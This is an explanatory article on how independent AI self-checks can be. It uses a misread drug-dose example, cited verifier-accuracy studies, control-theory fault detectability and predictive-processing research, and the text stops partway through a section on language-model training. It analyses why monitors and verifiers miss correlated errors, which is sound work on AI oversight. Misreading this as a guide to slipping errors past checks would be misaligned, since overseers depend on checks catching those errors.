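# How AI systems detect their own errors, and how independent their checks can be

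## What a self-check is and what it means for one to be independent

A self-check is a step in which an AI system judges its own output. For example, a language model may reread the answer it has just written, or a second copy of the model may review a program before anyone runs it. Developers like such checks because they cost little to run and need no human. Engineers distrusted self-review long before there were language models. NASA's software handbook warns that development teams cannot be completely objective about their own work. IEEE 1012, the standard for checking software, goes further and calls for the reviewing organisation to be technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) recounts. When a model reviews its own answer, the reviewer and the author have the same training and usually the same documents, so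 there is even more reason to doubt the reviewer's objectivity.

Suppose a hospital asks a language model to work out a dose of a drug given at 2 mg per kilogram of body weight. The chart lists the patient's weight as 154, in a column headed "lb". The model treats the figure as kilograms and writes 308 mg. The patient actually weighs about 70 kg and should get 140 mg. When asked to check its work, the model rereads the calculation, confirms that 154 times 2 is 308, and approves the dose.

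The generator is the process that produces an answer, an action or (in perception) a percept. The checker is the process that judges whether the generator's output is right, and here one model does both. An error is an output that is wrong about the task, so the dose is judged against the patient's real weight rather than the model's reading of the chart. After the misreading, the arithmetic is correct at every step, which is why the model found nothing wrong when it reread its work. The approval of 308 mg is a false acceptance, because the checker passed a wrong output. If the model had written 140 mg and then flagged it, that would have been a false rejection, which wastes time but harms nobody unless it delays the drug.

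Real models make mistakes of this sort. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026) tested Mistral Small 4 on unit conversions. After an audit allowed for formatting problems, 301 answers were still wrong, and 265 of those were off by an exact power of ten. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) switched units partway through worked solutions to school maths problems and gave 13 models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the solutions to finish. Even mid-sized models lost more than 5% of their accuracy. An error like 308 mg can also be harder to catch because it looks like a dose. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents flagged an explicit tool error in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%.

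Rejecting the dose would only have detected the error. To locate it, the checker has to point to the line with the weight, and to correct it, the checker has to arrive at 140. A model can have one of these abilities without the others. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) found that the models of that year were unreliable at finding a mistake in a chain of reasoning, but could repair the output once the experimenters told them where the mistake was. The later *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that the best long-context model scored 11% at diagnosing what had gone wrong on TRAIL, a benchmark of 148 long, annotated records of agents at work. A checker that can only detect errors is still useful, since the system can discard the answer and try again, or call a person.

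### What happens when a model rereads its work

The way a language model works explains why rereading is such a weak test. A language model is a very large mathematical function. Training adjusts its weights, which are billions of numbers that stay fixed in ordinary use. The model's input and output are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context is all the text available when it computes the next token, including instructions, documents and what it has already written. The computation runs through a stack of layers, and the activations are the numbers each layer passes to the next. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token, and sampling picks one token using those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Reinforcement learning is a form of training that scores the model's outputs and adjusts the weights to make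 high-scoring ones more likely.

When the hospital's model rereads its calculation, it uses the same weights that misread the chart, and its context now includes the "154 kg" it wrote earlier. A fresh context (a new session that shows the model the dose but not the conversation that produced it) removes that text but leaves the weights unchanged.

### Three meanings of "independent"

Structural independence means that different components generate and check the output. Evidential independence means that the checker uses information about the world that the generator did not use. Statistical independence means that the checker is no more likely to fail on cases where the generator fails than on other cases. Papers use these terms differently, so it helps to check their definitions before comparing them. For example, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a single-author preprint, uses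 "structural" for a reviewer that does not defer to the generator, and treats the use of a different model as a separate matter.

Suppose the hospital sends the dose to a model from another developer, along with the original model's summary, "patient weighs 154 kg". The second model is structurally independent, but it can't catch the error because it has only the wrong weight to work from. Ordinary code would have the same problem. In *FinVeriQA*, Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026) used a validator written in code to check a financial assistant's answers. When someone asked about NVIDIA's revenue, the assistant replied with sample figures for AMD, and the validator accepted the answer because every number matched the notes it was checking against.

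Separate components can also fail together when no bad summary passes between them. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models differed more in structure than programs from the same model, but their failures were still not independent. When the researchers inspected the failures by hand, they found that even dissimilar failure patterns often had the same root cause.

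If the original model can instead open the log of the ward's scale, which says 70 kg, its check catches the error even though the model's weights haven't changed. This check has evidential independence without structural independence. *VeriHarness* (2026) gives this as one reason a model can usefully check itself, since a targeted lookup or recomputation can bring up evidence that the earlier attempts left out. Rajpurohit and colleagues measured how much the evidence matters by corrupting one figure in the material that the writing model saw. With Mistral-7B, a check against that same material caught 35% of the resulting errors, and a check against the original passage caught 77%. With DeepSeek-R1-8B, the rates were 68% and 90%. Both models are small, and the study describes its numbers as an upper bound, so the gap between the two checks is more informative than the rates themselves.

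But the new evidence has to be relevant to the error. If the model had instead looked up the drug in the hospital's formulary, it would have consulted a source the generator never used. It would still have confirmed the dose of 2 mg per kilogram and approved 308 mg.

Whether a check can be statistically independent when nothing else about it is separate depends on why the model misread the heading. If the error came from random sampling and occurs in one reading in twenty on any chart, a second reading of the same chart in a fresh context will also be wrong one time in twenty, whether or not the first was. The check is then statistically independent, even though both readings use the same weights and evidence. But if the model misreads every chart with a certain layout, and one chart in twenty has that layout, the second reading will repeat the error every time.

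The evidence leans towards habit as the cause of models' errors with units. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) tested models on comparisons between quantities such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. The errors were regular enough that a simple linear formula over the numbers and units could predict which quantity a model would prefer. The experiment did not include rereading, but errors that regular will probably recur on a second reading.

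Among checkers with the same overall accuracy, the number of errors that get through depends on how statistically independent the checker is of the generator. Separate components and separate evidence can each provide this independence, but the hospital example shows that neither guarantees it. Independence alone doesn't make a checker good, since a coin toss is independent of the generator but useless as a check.

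### How many errors survive

The basic relation is short:

share of outputs that are wrong and accepted = P(error) × P(accept given error)

P(error) is how often the generator is wrong. P(accept given error) is the false-acceptance rate, the share of those wrong outputs that the checker passes. In both versions of the misread chart, the generator is wrong on 5% of charts. With random slips, the checker passes 5% of the wrong doses, so one dose in 400 is wrong and approved. With the troublesome layout, it passes all of them, so the rate rises to one in 20. The checker gives the right verdict on 95% of charts in both versions, so an assessor who knew only that number could not tell a good check from a worthless one. Multiplying the generator's error rate by the checker's average failure rate gives the correct rate of wrong, approved outputs only if the two kinds of failure are statistically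 independent.

Something close to this happens in practice. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) gives counts for two sizes of Llama 3.1 that judged their own solutions to MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The percentages are calculated from these counts.

| Model | Wrong answers | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Right verdicts | Wrong and accepted, share of all 500 |
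|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 205 | 70 (34%) | 29 of 295 | 401 (80%) | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 115 | 100 (87%) | 0 of 385 | 400 (80%) | 20% |

The larger model solves far more problems than the 8B model and judges its answers with the same average accuracy, but a larger share of its errors pass its own check because it approves nearly everything. For someone who sees only accepted answers, the two models are about equally reliable, with about one in five of those answers wrong. The 8B model reaches that rate by withholding a third of its answers.

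*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines "verifier gain" as the share of accepted answers that are correct, minus the share of all answers that are correct. The self-check's verifier gain is about 20 percentage points for the 8B model and about 2 for the 70B.

Average accuracy is most misleading when errors are rare. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback on students' programs. About 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. The judges typically recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge with exactly those rates would be right 91% of the time while accepting three quarters of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but it also rejected more valid feedback than any other judge.

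A checker's approval rate, the share of outputs it accepts, can differ from the generator's true accuracy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a checker that wrongly accepts 30% of bad outputs and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. Its approval rate overstates the generator's accuracy when that accuracy is below 75% and understates it when it is above 75%.

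A checker can have a high false-acceptance rate because it is lenient towards all errors or because it is especially bad at catching its own. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found both problems in six open-weight vision models that answered questions about medical images and then judged the answers in a fresh context. The models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers, and all six accepted their own errors more readily than the other models' errors, even after a statistical adjustment for leniency. Stronger models are not clearly free of this bias. In *PROVE* (2026), also on medical images, GPT-5.4 was the best checker tested, but every model, including GPT-5.4, did worst on its own outputs. Results on frontier mathematics are more mixed. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at rejecting its own wrong work, while GPT-5 had more trouble with Gemini's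 errors than with its own.

The false-acceptance rate therefore depends on both the generator and the checker. As Ghanem points out, the same checker may be independent of one generator and closely tied to another. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, concludes that testers have to measure the rate on the generator's own wrong outputs. A checker can do very well on planted errors and still miss the ones its generator tends to make.

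### Questions for a builder or an assessor

The order matters here, because each answer narrows the next.

1. What does the check compare? The hospital's model compared a product with its factors and never compared the weight with the patient. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a verifier that got 42 of 42 unit cases right and failed in use anyway, because the model under test had handed it the wrong subproblems.
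2. Which errors can it not see? Any error that alters both sides of the comparison in the same way leaves no difference to detect.
3. Where does it run? The model may check within the same answer, in a later turn, or in a fresh context, and each choice puts different text in front of it.
4. How often does it fail together with the generator? Reasoning about the design will not settle this. Someone has to collect the generator's own errors and count how many the checker passes.
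5. What would change that? For the hospital, the scale's log would probably do more than a second model, which would cost extra and, given the same summary, approve the same 308 mg.

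## Finding the errors that a feedback loop cannot see

When the hospital's model reread its calculation, it missed the error because the misread weight was on both sides of the comparison and cancelled out. Control engineers, who design machines that hold a temperature or a speed steady, faced this problem decades before AI developers. Their machines are often simple enough for the engineers to prove which faults a check will miss.

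### How a loop can hold the wrong value

Drug makers store samples in stability chambers, cabinets that keep the air at a fixed humidity while the samples age. Suppose the target humidity, called the reference, is 50% relative humidity. The chamber and its humidifier are the plant, the engineers' word for the system they want to control. A sensor measures the humidity, and a comparator subtracts the reading from the reference to get the measured error. The controller turns the measured error into a command to add or remove moisture. The humidity changes, the sensor takes another reading, and the cycle repeats.

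Many controllers have integral action, meaning they add up the measured error over time and use the running total to set the command. The total keeps changing while there is any measured error, so the system can settle only when that error is zero. Lecture notes from Stanford University list this as the main benefit of integral action.

Write r for the reference, x for the true humidity and y for the reading. If the sensor has a constant bias b, then y = x + b. The loop settles when y = r, which means that

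x = r − b

The measured error is now zero, but the humidity is wrong by b. The trade magazine PharmTech (2006) describes a sensor that drifts until it sends the signal for 50% when the chamber is at 48%. The display shows 50%. The alarm should go off below 45% or above 55%, but it uses the same signal, so it stays silent even if the drift continues until the air is far outside the permitted range.

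When the sensor began to read high, the controller made the humidity wrong by drying the air until the reading came back to 50%. This would have been the right response if the air really had become damper. The loop has only the reading, so it treats both cases the same way. The usual notation makes it easy to overlook the difference between a quantity and its measurement. Lecture notes from Lund University, for example, use y for the quantity to be controlled and also call it the "measurement signal".

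### Checking the sensor against a model

One way to check the sensor is to predict what it should read. The prediction comes from an observer, a mathematical model that runs alongside the plant and receives the same commands. The residual is the difference between the actual reading and the prediction. *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* (1975) already covers statistical tests on such differences. *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems* (Chow and Willsky, 1984) divides failure detection into two stages, generating a residual and then deciding whether it indicates a failure. The simplest decision rule is to declare a failure when the size of the residual exceeds a threshold.

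To keep the mathematics short, assume that the humidity changes only when the controller adds or removes moisture:

x′ = u

Here x′ is the rate at which the humidity changes and u is the command, both in percentage points per minute. Engineers call such a plant an integrator, because x is the sum of all past commands. The observer keeps an estimate x̂ of the humidity and updates it by the rule

x̂′ = u + L(y − x̂)

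The first term applies the command to the estimate. The second term pulls the estimate towards the reading, at a speed that depends on the positive number L. Without the second term, an error in the starting estimate would never go away.

Call the residual d, so that d = y − x̂. As long as the bias is constant, the reading changes at the same rate as the humidity, which is u. Subtracting the observer's rule from this gives

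d′ = u − (u + Ld) = −Ld

The residual therefore decays exponentially, whatever the size of the bias. Suppose L is 0.5 per minute and the bias jumps from 0 to 2 percentage points. The residual jumps to 2, drops to 0.74 after two minutes and is about 0.01 after ten. By then the observer's estimate has moved to x + 2, so it matches the sensor reading again and both are wrong by the same amount.

A gradual drift is even harder to catch. If the bias changes at the rate b′, the equation becomes d′ = b′ − Ld, and the residual settles at b′/L. For a sensor that drifts by 2 points over 30 days, the residual is less than 0.0001 points, which is too small to distinguish from the noise of any real humidity sensor.

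Setting L to zero would make the observer ignore the sensor. A jump of 2 points would then stay in the residual permanently, but so would the effects of every error in the model. If a worn door seal lets out 0.01 points of humidity per minute and the model omits this, the residual grows by 0.6 points every hour even when the sensor works perfectly. *Redundancy Relations and Robust Failure Detection* (Chow, Lou and colleagues, 1984) treats this as the central difficulty of its subject, because the residual should respond strongly to failures and weakly to model errors, yet the two can have similar effects on the measurements.

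### Faults that no residual reveals for long

The limit comes from the plant and its sensors, so a better observer would not remove it. Nyberg (1997), in *Parity Functions as Universal Residual Generators and Tool for Fault Detectability Analysis*, calls a fault detectable if some residual can be built that responds only to that fault, and strongly detectable if a constant fault leaves a lasting residual. The chamber's bias is detectable because it produces a pulse in the residual when it appears, but it isn't strongly detectable because the pulse is gone an hour later.

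Nyberg applied these definitions to an inverted pendulum with three sensors. Earlier researchers had shown that one kind of observer could not strongly detect a fault in the first sensor, and had asked whether another design could. Nyberg proved that no linear design can. Nothing else in the model depends on the quantity that the first sensor measures, which in the usual version of this problem is the position of the cart carrying the pendulum. The pendulum swings the same way wherever the cart is, so a position sensor that reads 2 cm too far to the right gives exactly the same readings as a working sensor on a cart 2 cm further right. In general, a fault is undetectable if it affects the measurements in the same way as something that can happen in normal operation.

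An integrator in the plant often causes this problem, but Nyberg shows in *Criterions for Detectability and Strong Detectability of Faults in Linear Systems* that an integrator is neither necessary nor sufficient to cause it. The designer therefore has to analyse the particular system.

A real chamber leaks, for instance, so it isn't a pure integrator. Suppose the room is at 30% and the chamber loses moisture in proportion to the difference in humidity, at a rate a. Holding 48% takes less moisture than holding 50%, and an observer whose model includes the leak rate can detect this. The residual then settles at ab/(a + L) instead of decaying to zero. With a at 0.01 per minute and the same L as before, a bias of 2 points leaves a residual of 0.04. This residual is small, and it is only as reliable as the modeled leak rate. If the true rate were 11% higher than the model's, the residual would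 be zero again.

Aircraft are a larger example. In *Identifiability of Additive Actuator and Sensor Faults by State Augmentation*, Joshi, González and Upchurch proved that if every sensor may be biased, the size of constant sensor biases cannot be determined for any plant that contains an integrator. If some sensors are known to be unbiased, the biases can be determined only if those sensors respond to the integrating quantity. Adding a feedback loop makes no difference, because the loop acts on the same biased readings.

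The model of a large transport aircraft has no integrator, and all 65 combinations of sensors and biases were identifiable. For a small unmanned aircraft with five sensors, 16 of the 31 possible combinations were not identifiable. The small aircraft's model integrates altitude, which only one sensor measures, and exactly 16 of the 31 combinations include a bias in that sensor. The other four sensors cannot replace it, however accurate they are, because they would give the same readings if the aircraft were 100 metres higher.

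### What a second sensor adds

Now put a second humidity sensor in the chamber. The readings are y1 = x + b1 and y2 = x + b2, and their difference is

y1 − y2 = b1 − b2

The true humidity cancels out of the difference, and no model of the chamber is needed. If only the first sensor is biased, the difference stays at 2 points for as long as the bias lasts, so even a slow drift eventually crosses a threshold. The difference doesn't show which sensor is wrong, so engineers need another source of information, such as a third sensor, to find out. *Improved sensor fault detection isolation and mitigation using multiple observers approach* (2017) describes banks of observers that each leave out one sensor, so that the pattern of residuals points to the faulty one.

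If both sensors read 2 points too high, the difference between their readings is zero. This could happen if a technician calibrated them against the same faulty standard. It is a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes the generator and the checker fail together. Buying the second sensor from another manufacturer would not prevent it, because the fault is in the standard.

A duplicate sensor is physical redundancy. Analytical redundancy replaces the duplicate with a known relation between different measurements. For example, an engineer can calculate relative humidity from two thermometers, one dry and one with a wet wick around its bulb, and compare the result with the humidity sensor's reading. Chow, Lou and colleagues call such a calculated value a "synthetic measurement". They state that all failure detection methods depend on some kind of redundancy. They express this redundancy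 through parity checks, which are combinations of present and past readings and commands that should equal zero when nothing has failed.

A parity check only helps if the fault doesn't cancel out of it. For the idealised chamber, one valid check is

(reading now) − (reading a minute ago) − (moisture added since) = 0

A constant bias is in both readings, so the check still gives zero. The observer has the same problem. According to Nyberg, Potter and Suman applied parity checks in 1977 to sensors that measure related quantities at the same moment, and Chow and Willsky extended them to readings taken at different times. In 1991 Gertler introduced a more general version that is equivalent to the whole class of linear residual generators. These methods differ in convenience, but none can get lasting evidence of a fault from readings that don't contain it.

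Analytical redundancy saves hardware but makes the check harder to certify. Hu and Seiler explain that an assessor can evaluate duplicated components from known hardware failure rates, but must also account for the detection algorithm when evaluating an analytical check. Engineers can reduce the risk from the algorithm by judging each relation separately. According to Chow, Lou and colleagues, the designers of an early flight-tested system on NASA's F-8 research aircraft did this by splitting up the aircraft's dynamics to see how reliable each source of information was.

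### The same analysis for a language model

The parts of the loop have rough counterparts when a language model reviews its own answer. The reference is the request as the model has understood it. The sensor is the model's reading of the documents and of its own draft, along with what it recalls from training. The comparator is its judgement of whether the draft meets the request. The controller is the process of revising the draft, and the plant is the draft itself.

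In the chamber, the measured error is r − (x + b), which equals (r − b) − x. A sensor that reads 2 points too high therefore has the same effect as a reference that is 2 points too low. Language models can go wrong in both ways. If the doctor asks for a single dose and the model works out the daily total, the reference is wrong. If the model wrongly recalls that the drug is given at 2 mg per kilogram, the sensor is biased. A check that relies on the same reading of the question, or on the same belief, will find that the answer fits. Asking the model to be more careful doesn't add the missing information.

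A slip, by contrast, can be detected from the answer itself. If the model had written that 154 times 2 is 318, redoing the multiplication would expose the mistake. Rereading the answer would likewise expose a conclusion that contradicts the second paragraph.

A text can also contain analytical redundancy. Suppose the chart gives the patient's height as 175 cm and the body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) as 22.9. Together these imply a weight of 70 kg. A model that checks its figure of 154 kg against them will find a large discrepancy without consulting a new document. But if the model calculated the body mass index itself from 154 kg, it will have written 50.3, and the three figures will agree.

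Models that work through long tasks often keep running notes, which can behave like the observer's estimate. Once "weight: 154 kg" is in the notes, later calculations use it and later checks confirm it. The error is easiest to catch when it first enters, while the notes still contain something that contradicts it. In the study by Rajpurohit and colleagues, the validator that accepted AMD's figures as NVIDIA's was comparing an answer with notes that were already wrong. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a similar problem in self-driving cars, where a guard that tests manoeuvres against the car's own model of the road depends on that model being accurate.

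### Where the comparison with control is loose

For a language model, the analysis yields a list of likely blind spots. Joshi and colleagues wrote down the equations for the aircraft and proved which errors are undetectable, but nobody can do that for a language model's task. A text has no continuous state that changes according to a known equation, and repeated revision is not guaranteed to settle.

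The model also has no fixed set-point. It interprets the request each time it reads it, and a second interpretation may differ from the first. Random misreadings are therefore more like noise than a constant bias, so the control example applies best to habitual errors.

A model's beliefs are also less consistent than a sensor's readings. A model may state something false in an answer and still have learned facts that contradict it, which a well-chosen question could bring out. So a checker with the same weights won't necessarily repeat every error. Even the checks that Rajpurohit and colleagues ran against corrupted material caught some of the errors, possibly because other figures in the passage contradicted the altered one.

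The last difference is that a language model is less reliable at comparison than a control loop. The comparator in a control loop performs a subtraction and almost never gets it wrong, but a language model can miss a contradiction even when it is in the text it is checking. Llama 3.1 70B accepted most of its own wrong answers to mathematics problems, and at least some of those errors were probably visible in the sense used here. The design of a check determines which errors it could catch, but only a test will show how often it catches them.

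### Tracing what the two sides share

A builder can apply all this without equations. The first step is to write down the two things that the check compares and trace each back to its sources. In the hospital example, the check compares the draft's 308 mg with the product that the model recalculated, and both came from a weight of 154 and a dose of 2 mg per kilogram. The builder then lists everything that appears in both traces and treats any error in it as undetected.

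| Shared by both sides | Error to treat as undetected | Evidence that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's reading of the request | A daily total where the doctor wanted a single dose | The doctor's answer when asked which was meant |
| The weight and its unit | Pounds read as kilograms | The scale's log, or height and body mass index |
| The dose per kilogram | An outdated figure in the hospital's formulary | The manufacturer's current data sheet |
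| The model's weights | A habitual mistake with this kind of chart | A reader without the same habit |

Calling these errors "undetected" means setting their false-acceptance rate to 100% in the formula for surviving errors until someone has measured it. That may be too high for some of them, but in a hospital it is more dangerous to set the rate too low.

Each new source of evidence must be traced in the same way. The scale's log would show that the patient weighs 70 kg, which would reveal that pounds and kilograms had been confused. But if the nurse copied the chart's 154 lb from the same scale, a calibration error would make both figures wrong, and comparing them would not reveal it.

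## What prediction error can and cannot reveal

The observer in the humidity chamber predicted what the sensor should read and compared that with the actual reading. According to predictive processing, an influential theory in neuroscience and philosophy, the brain does something similar with everything a person sees, hears and feels. On this theory, a percept is the brain's best guess about what is causing its sensory input. The brain corrects that guess using the prediction error, the mismatch between predicted and received input. Perception would then have a built-in self-check, and hallucinations would be cases where the check fails.

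### A hierarchy that predicts its own input

The idea goes back to the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz in the 1860s. The neuroscientist Karl Friston gives it a mathematical form in *A theory of cortical responses* (2005), which describes the cortex as a stack of levels, each with two populations of cells. Representation units hold the current estimate of what is out there and send predictions to the level below. Error units in that lower level compare the prediction with what the level currently represents and send the difference back up. The higher level then adjusts its estimate to make the error as small as possible. For example, if the estimate "face" predicts an edge where the eye finds none, the error travels up and the estimate changes.

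In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard built a network of this kind and trained it on natural images. Friston describes how it reproduced a puzzling behavior of some cells in the visual cortex, which respond strongly to a short line but fall quiet when the line gets longer. Natural images contain mostly long lines, so the network learned to predict long ones. Its error units responded when a short line didn't match the prediction and stayed quiet when a long line did. Quiet error units therefore indicate that the input was expected, but not that the estimate is right.

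Researchers have not settled whether the brain works this way. Kogo and Trengove (2015), in *Is predictive coding theory articulated enough to be testable?*, questioned whether the theory was specified well enough to test. A later study of human brain signals, *A quantitative model reveals a frequency ordering of prediction and prediction-error signals*, says that direct evidence for some of the theory's core claims is still lacking. But the arithmetic of weighing predictions against evidence applies to any system that does it, biological or not.

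### How a strong prior outweighs the evidence

The theory weights each prediction error by its precision, which is the inverse of variance and measures how reliable a signal is. In fog, visual signals are imprecise, so expectations count for more.

Suppose a system expects a quantity to be 0, with precision 9, and then receives a signal of 10, with precision 1. The expectation is called the prior. If both follow the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, the best estimate is their average, weighted by precision:

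estimate = (9 × 0 + 1 × 10) / (9 + 1) = 1

So the signal of 10 moves the estimate only to 1. With the two precisions swapped, the estimate would be 9.

A predictive system can reach the same answer step by step. The simplest rule, as *Predictive coding and neurocomputational psychiatry* presents it, changes the estimate by a learning rate times the prediction error. In this example the estimate can disagree with both the signal and the prior, so the rule needs a term for each:

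change in μ = η × [1 × (10 − μ) − 9 × (μ − 0)]

Here μ is the current estimate and η is the learning rate. With η at 0.05, the estimate goes from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and settles at 1. At 1, the two terms both equal 9, so they cancel.

The estimate settles 9 away from the signal. The evidence of a fault stays in the residual here, instead of fading as it did in the humidity chamber, but the prior outweighs it.

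If the prior and both precisions were right, signals would have a standard deviation of about 1.05 around 0, so a signal of 10, more than nine standard deviations away, should almost never occur. A statistician would conclude that something in the model was wrong. The weighted average includes no such test. It moves a tenth of the way to the signal whether the signal is 1 or 1,000. The system can notice the problem only if it also uses the size of its errors to revise its precisions. Friston's scheme does learn precisions from errors, but a system that has learned too high a precision for its prior will discount the evidence until it revises that precision.

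More evidence helps if it is independent. Nine independent signals, each reading 10, would raise the estimate to 5. A system that read one signal nine times and counted the readings as independent would become confident without good reason.

### Hearing a tone that is not there

If a strong prior can almost suppress a contrary signal, it might also produce a percept without any signal. In *Pavlovian conditioning-induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors*, Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017) tested this explanation of hallucinations on 59 people in four groups: people with a psychotic illness who heard voices, people with a psychotic illness who did not, people with no diagnosis who heard voices every day, and people with no diagnosis who did not.

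The researchers first found the faintest tone each participant could detect in white noise. Participants then saw a checkerboard 360 times and reported each time whether a tone came with it, holding the button down longer if they were more confident. Early in the session a tone usually came with the checkerboard, so participants learned to expect one. Later the researchers played fainter tones and, more and more often, no tone at all.

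All four groups reported some tones that nobody had played. People who heard voices in daily life, with or without a diagnosis, reported these absent tones more often and more confidently than the others. The groups differed only when the tone was absent or very faint, which is when a prior should matter most. Brain scans showed regions responsive to real tones were more active when people reported an absent tone than when they correctly reported silence. This suggests they heard something rather than just guessed.

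Powers and colleagues then fitted a model with a parameter for the weight of the prior relative to the sound. A value of 1 gives them equal weight, and higher values favour the prior. The fitted value was higher in the people who heard voices, again regardless of diagnosis. Psychotic illness was associated with a different problem, failing to recognise how quickly the link between checkerboard and tone was changing.

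Each group had only 14 or 15 people. Some researchers instead attribute hallucinations to priors that are too weak, which would leave the brain with spurious errors to explain. *Investigating the lateralisation of experimentally induced auditory verbal hallucinations* used a spoken word and found that people prone to hallucinations gave fewer false reports, but the statistical evidence for this was uncertain. Strong priors are a plausible cause of some hallucinations, but the experiments do not show that they are the general cause.

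### Telling perception from imagination

Someone who hears a voice can also judge whether it came from the senses or from their own mind. This kind of judgment is called reality monitoring. *The Generative Adversarial Brain* explains that some psychologists use the term only for memories and call the same judgment about a current experience "reality testing".

In 1910 the psychologist Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects on a wall while she secretly projected faint pictures of the same objects there. Her participants mistook the projections for their own imagination. The experiment is hard to repeat with the same person, because anyone who learns that real pictures may appear starts looking for them. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, avoided this problem by recruiting several hundred people online and giving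 each only one critical trial.

Participants imagined a pattern of tilted stripes while they watched moving visual noise. On the last trial, without warning, real stripes gradually appeared in the noise until they were just about detectable. For some participants the real stripes had the same tilt as the imagined ones, and for others they were at right angles to them. Participants then rated how vivid their imagery had been and said whether the stripes had been real.

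People judged the matching stripes real in 41% of cases, against 25% for stripes at right angles. If the brain used the intention to imagine to explain away matching input, as Perky's result suggests, they should have judged the matching stripes real less often. Those who judged them real also rated their imagery as more vivid. In a second experiment, with 339 people and no real stripes, those who wrongly thought they had seen something real again reported more vivid imagery. Dijkstra and Fleming conclude that the brain mixes the imagined and perceived signals and judges the mixture real if its strength exceeds a threshold.

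On this account, the check on a signal's source relies on the strength of that same signal, so a strong enough mental image passes as real. But strength in the sense of vividness can't fully explain how people tell images from reality. *Imagery*, a paper on the theory of mental images, points out that people can vividly imagine impossible objects and can often summon or move an image at will. Trying to move an apparent object is a better test of whether it is real than looking harder at it, because the attempt produces new evidence.

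### Testing a model with input that the model interprets

Drawing on predictive processing, the philosopher Jakob Hohwy argues that the brain has access to the world only through its sensory input, which it interprets with the same model it is testing. It can detect that a prediction has failed, but it can't compare the model with the world directly. It therefore can't tell a wrong model that predicts the input well from a right one.

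One reply is that a person's senses do not all depend on the same assumptions. A straight stick looks bent when half of it is under water, and looking again does not correct the error. A person who runs a hand along the stick feels no bend, because the refraction that causes the visual error does not affect touch. The two sensations are still only partly independent evidence, since the same brain interprets both.

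Action can also help expose errors. Friston and Stephan (2007), in *Free-energy and the brain*, distinguish two ways for a system to reduce its surprise: it can change its expectations, or it can change how it samples the environment. The second is central to the philosopher Andy Clark's account of the mind. Someone unsure about the stick can pull it out of the water. But action can also keep an error from being corrected. A person who believes that every dog bites will avoid dogs, and so never meet the evidence against the belief.

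Hohwy's argument rules out certifying the model by inspecting it alone, but it leaves room for evidence that the suspected error would not distort.

### One alarm for a self-driving car

*Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020) proposes using prediction error as the fault alarm of an autonomous vehicle. One motive was the 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her, from vehicle to "other" to bicycle. Each change discarded the history of her movements, so the software never correctly predicted her path.

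In the proposed design, the car keeps a model of its surroundings and uses it to predict what each sensor's software should report next. If the difference between the prediction and the report is small, the car makes a modest update to the model. If this error is large, a slower level of reasoning takes over. Suppose a camera has been tracking a van and now reports a bicycle, because someone has painted one on the van's rear doors. The model predicted a van, so the error is large. The slower level can apply the rule that bicycles are not allowed on the motorway and keep classifying the object as a van.

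The car can respond to a large error by adjusting or ignoring a sensor, revising its model, or changing its situation, for instance by moving into the shade of a lorry when the sun dazzles the cameras. A broken sensor, a misleading image and a pedestrian stepping into the road can all produce a large error, so the car can detect that something is wrong without identifying the cause. If an overturned lorry hides the cars behind it, their disappearance produces a large error even when the software fails to recognise the lorry.

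A small error is much harder to interpret. Jha and colleagues give the example of a car whose vision system is blind to red cars. The sensors report no red cars, so the model contains none and predicts none, and the next reports match the prediction. The error stays small until the car hits a red car or something else reveals that one is there. Rushby's slides on the design, *Model-Centered Assurance for Safe Autonomy* (2021), therefore attach a condition to the rule that a small error means all is well: "Sound, provided no systematic faults".

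The alarm cannot check this condition itself, so developers have to establish it another way. Jha and colleagues suggest driving the system through a few million miles of simulated road and comparing the model it builds with the simulated world. This comparison uses the true location of every red car, which is not available to the car's own alarm. It will still miss any fault that depends on something the simulator does not reproduce, such as the glare from a particular kind of paint.

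Rushby also suggests building a second model in a deliberately different way and periodically swapping it with the first. This helps only if the second model can detect red cars. Jha and colleagues warn that different interpretations of the same sensor data may fail together, and they put more trust in different kinds of sensor. A radar does not respond to colour, so it could detect a red car that the cameras' software had missed. The argument for the design includes no case study or mathematics, and Rushby ends his slides by calling for experimental validation.

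### What a language model compares its predictions with

Language models learn from prediction error too. During training, the model predicts each next token in a passage of real text. The error, or surprise, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose the text reads "weight 154 lb", and after "154" the model gives "kg" a probability of 98% and "lb" 2%. The surprise is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9, and training adjusts the weights to make "lb" more likely in similar contexts. The text comes from outside the model, so it can contradict the prediction.

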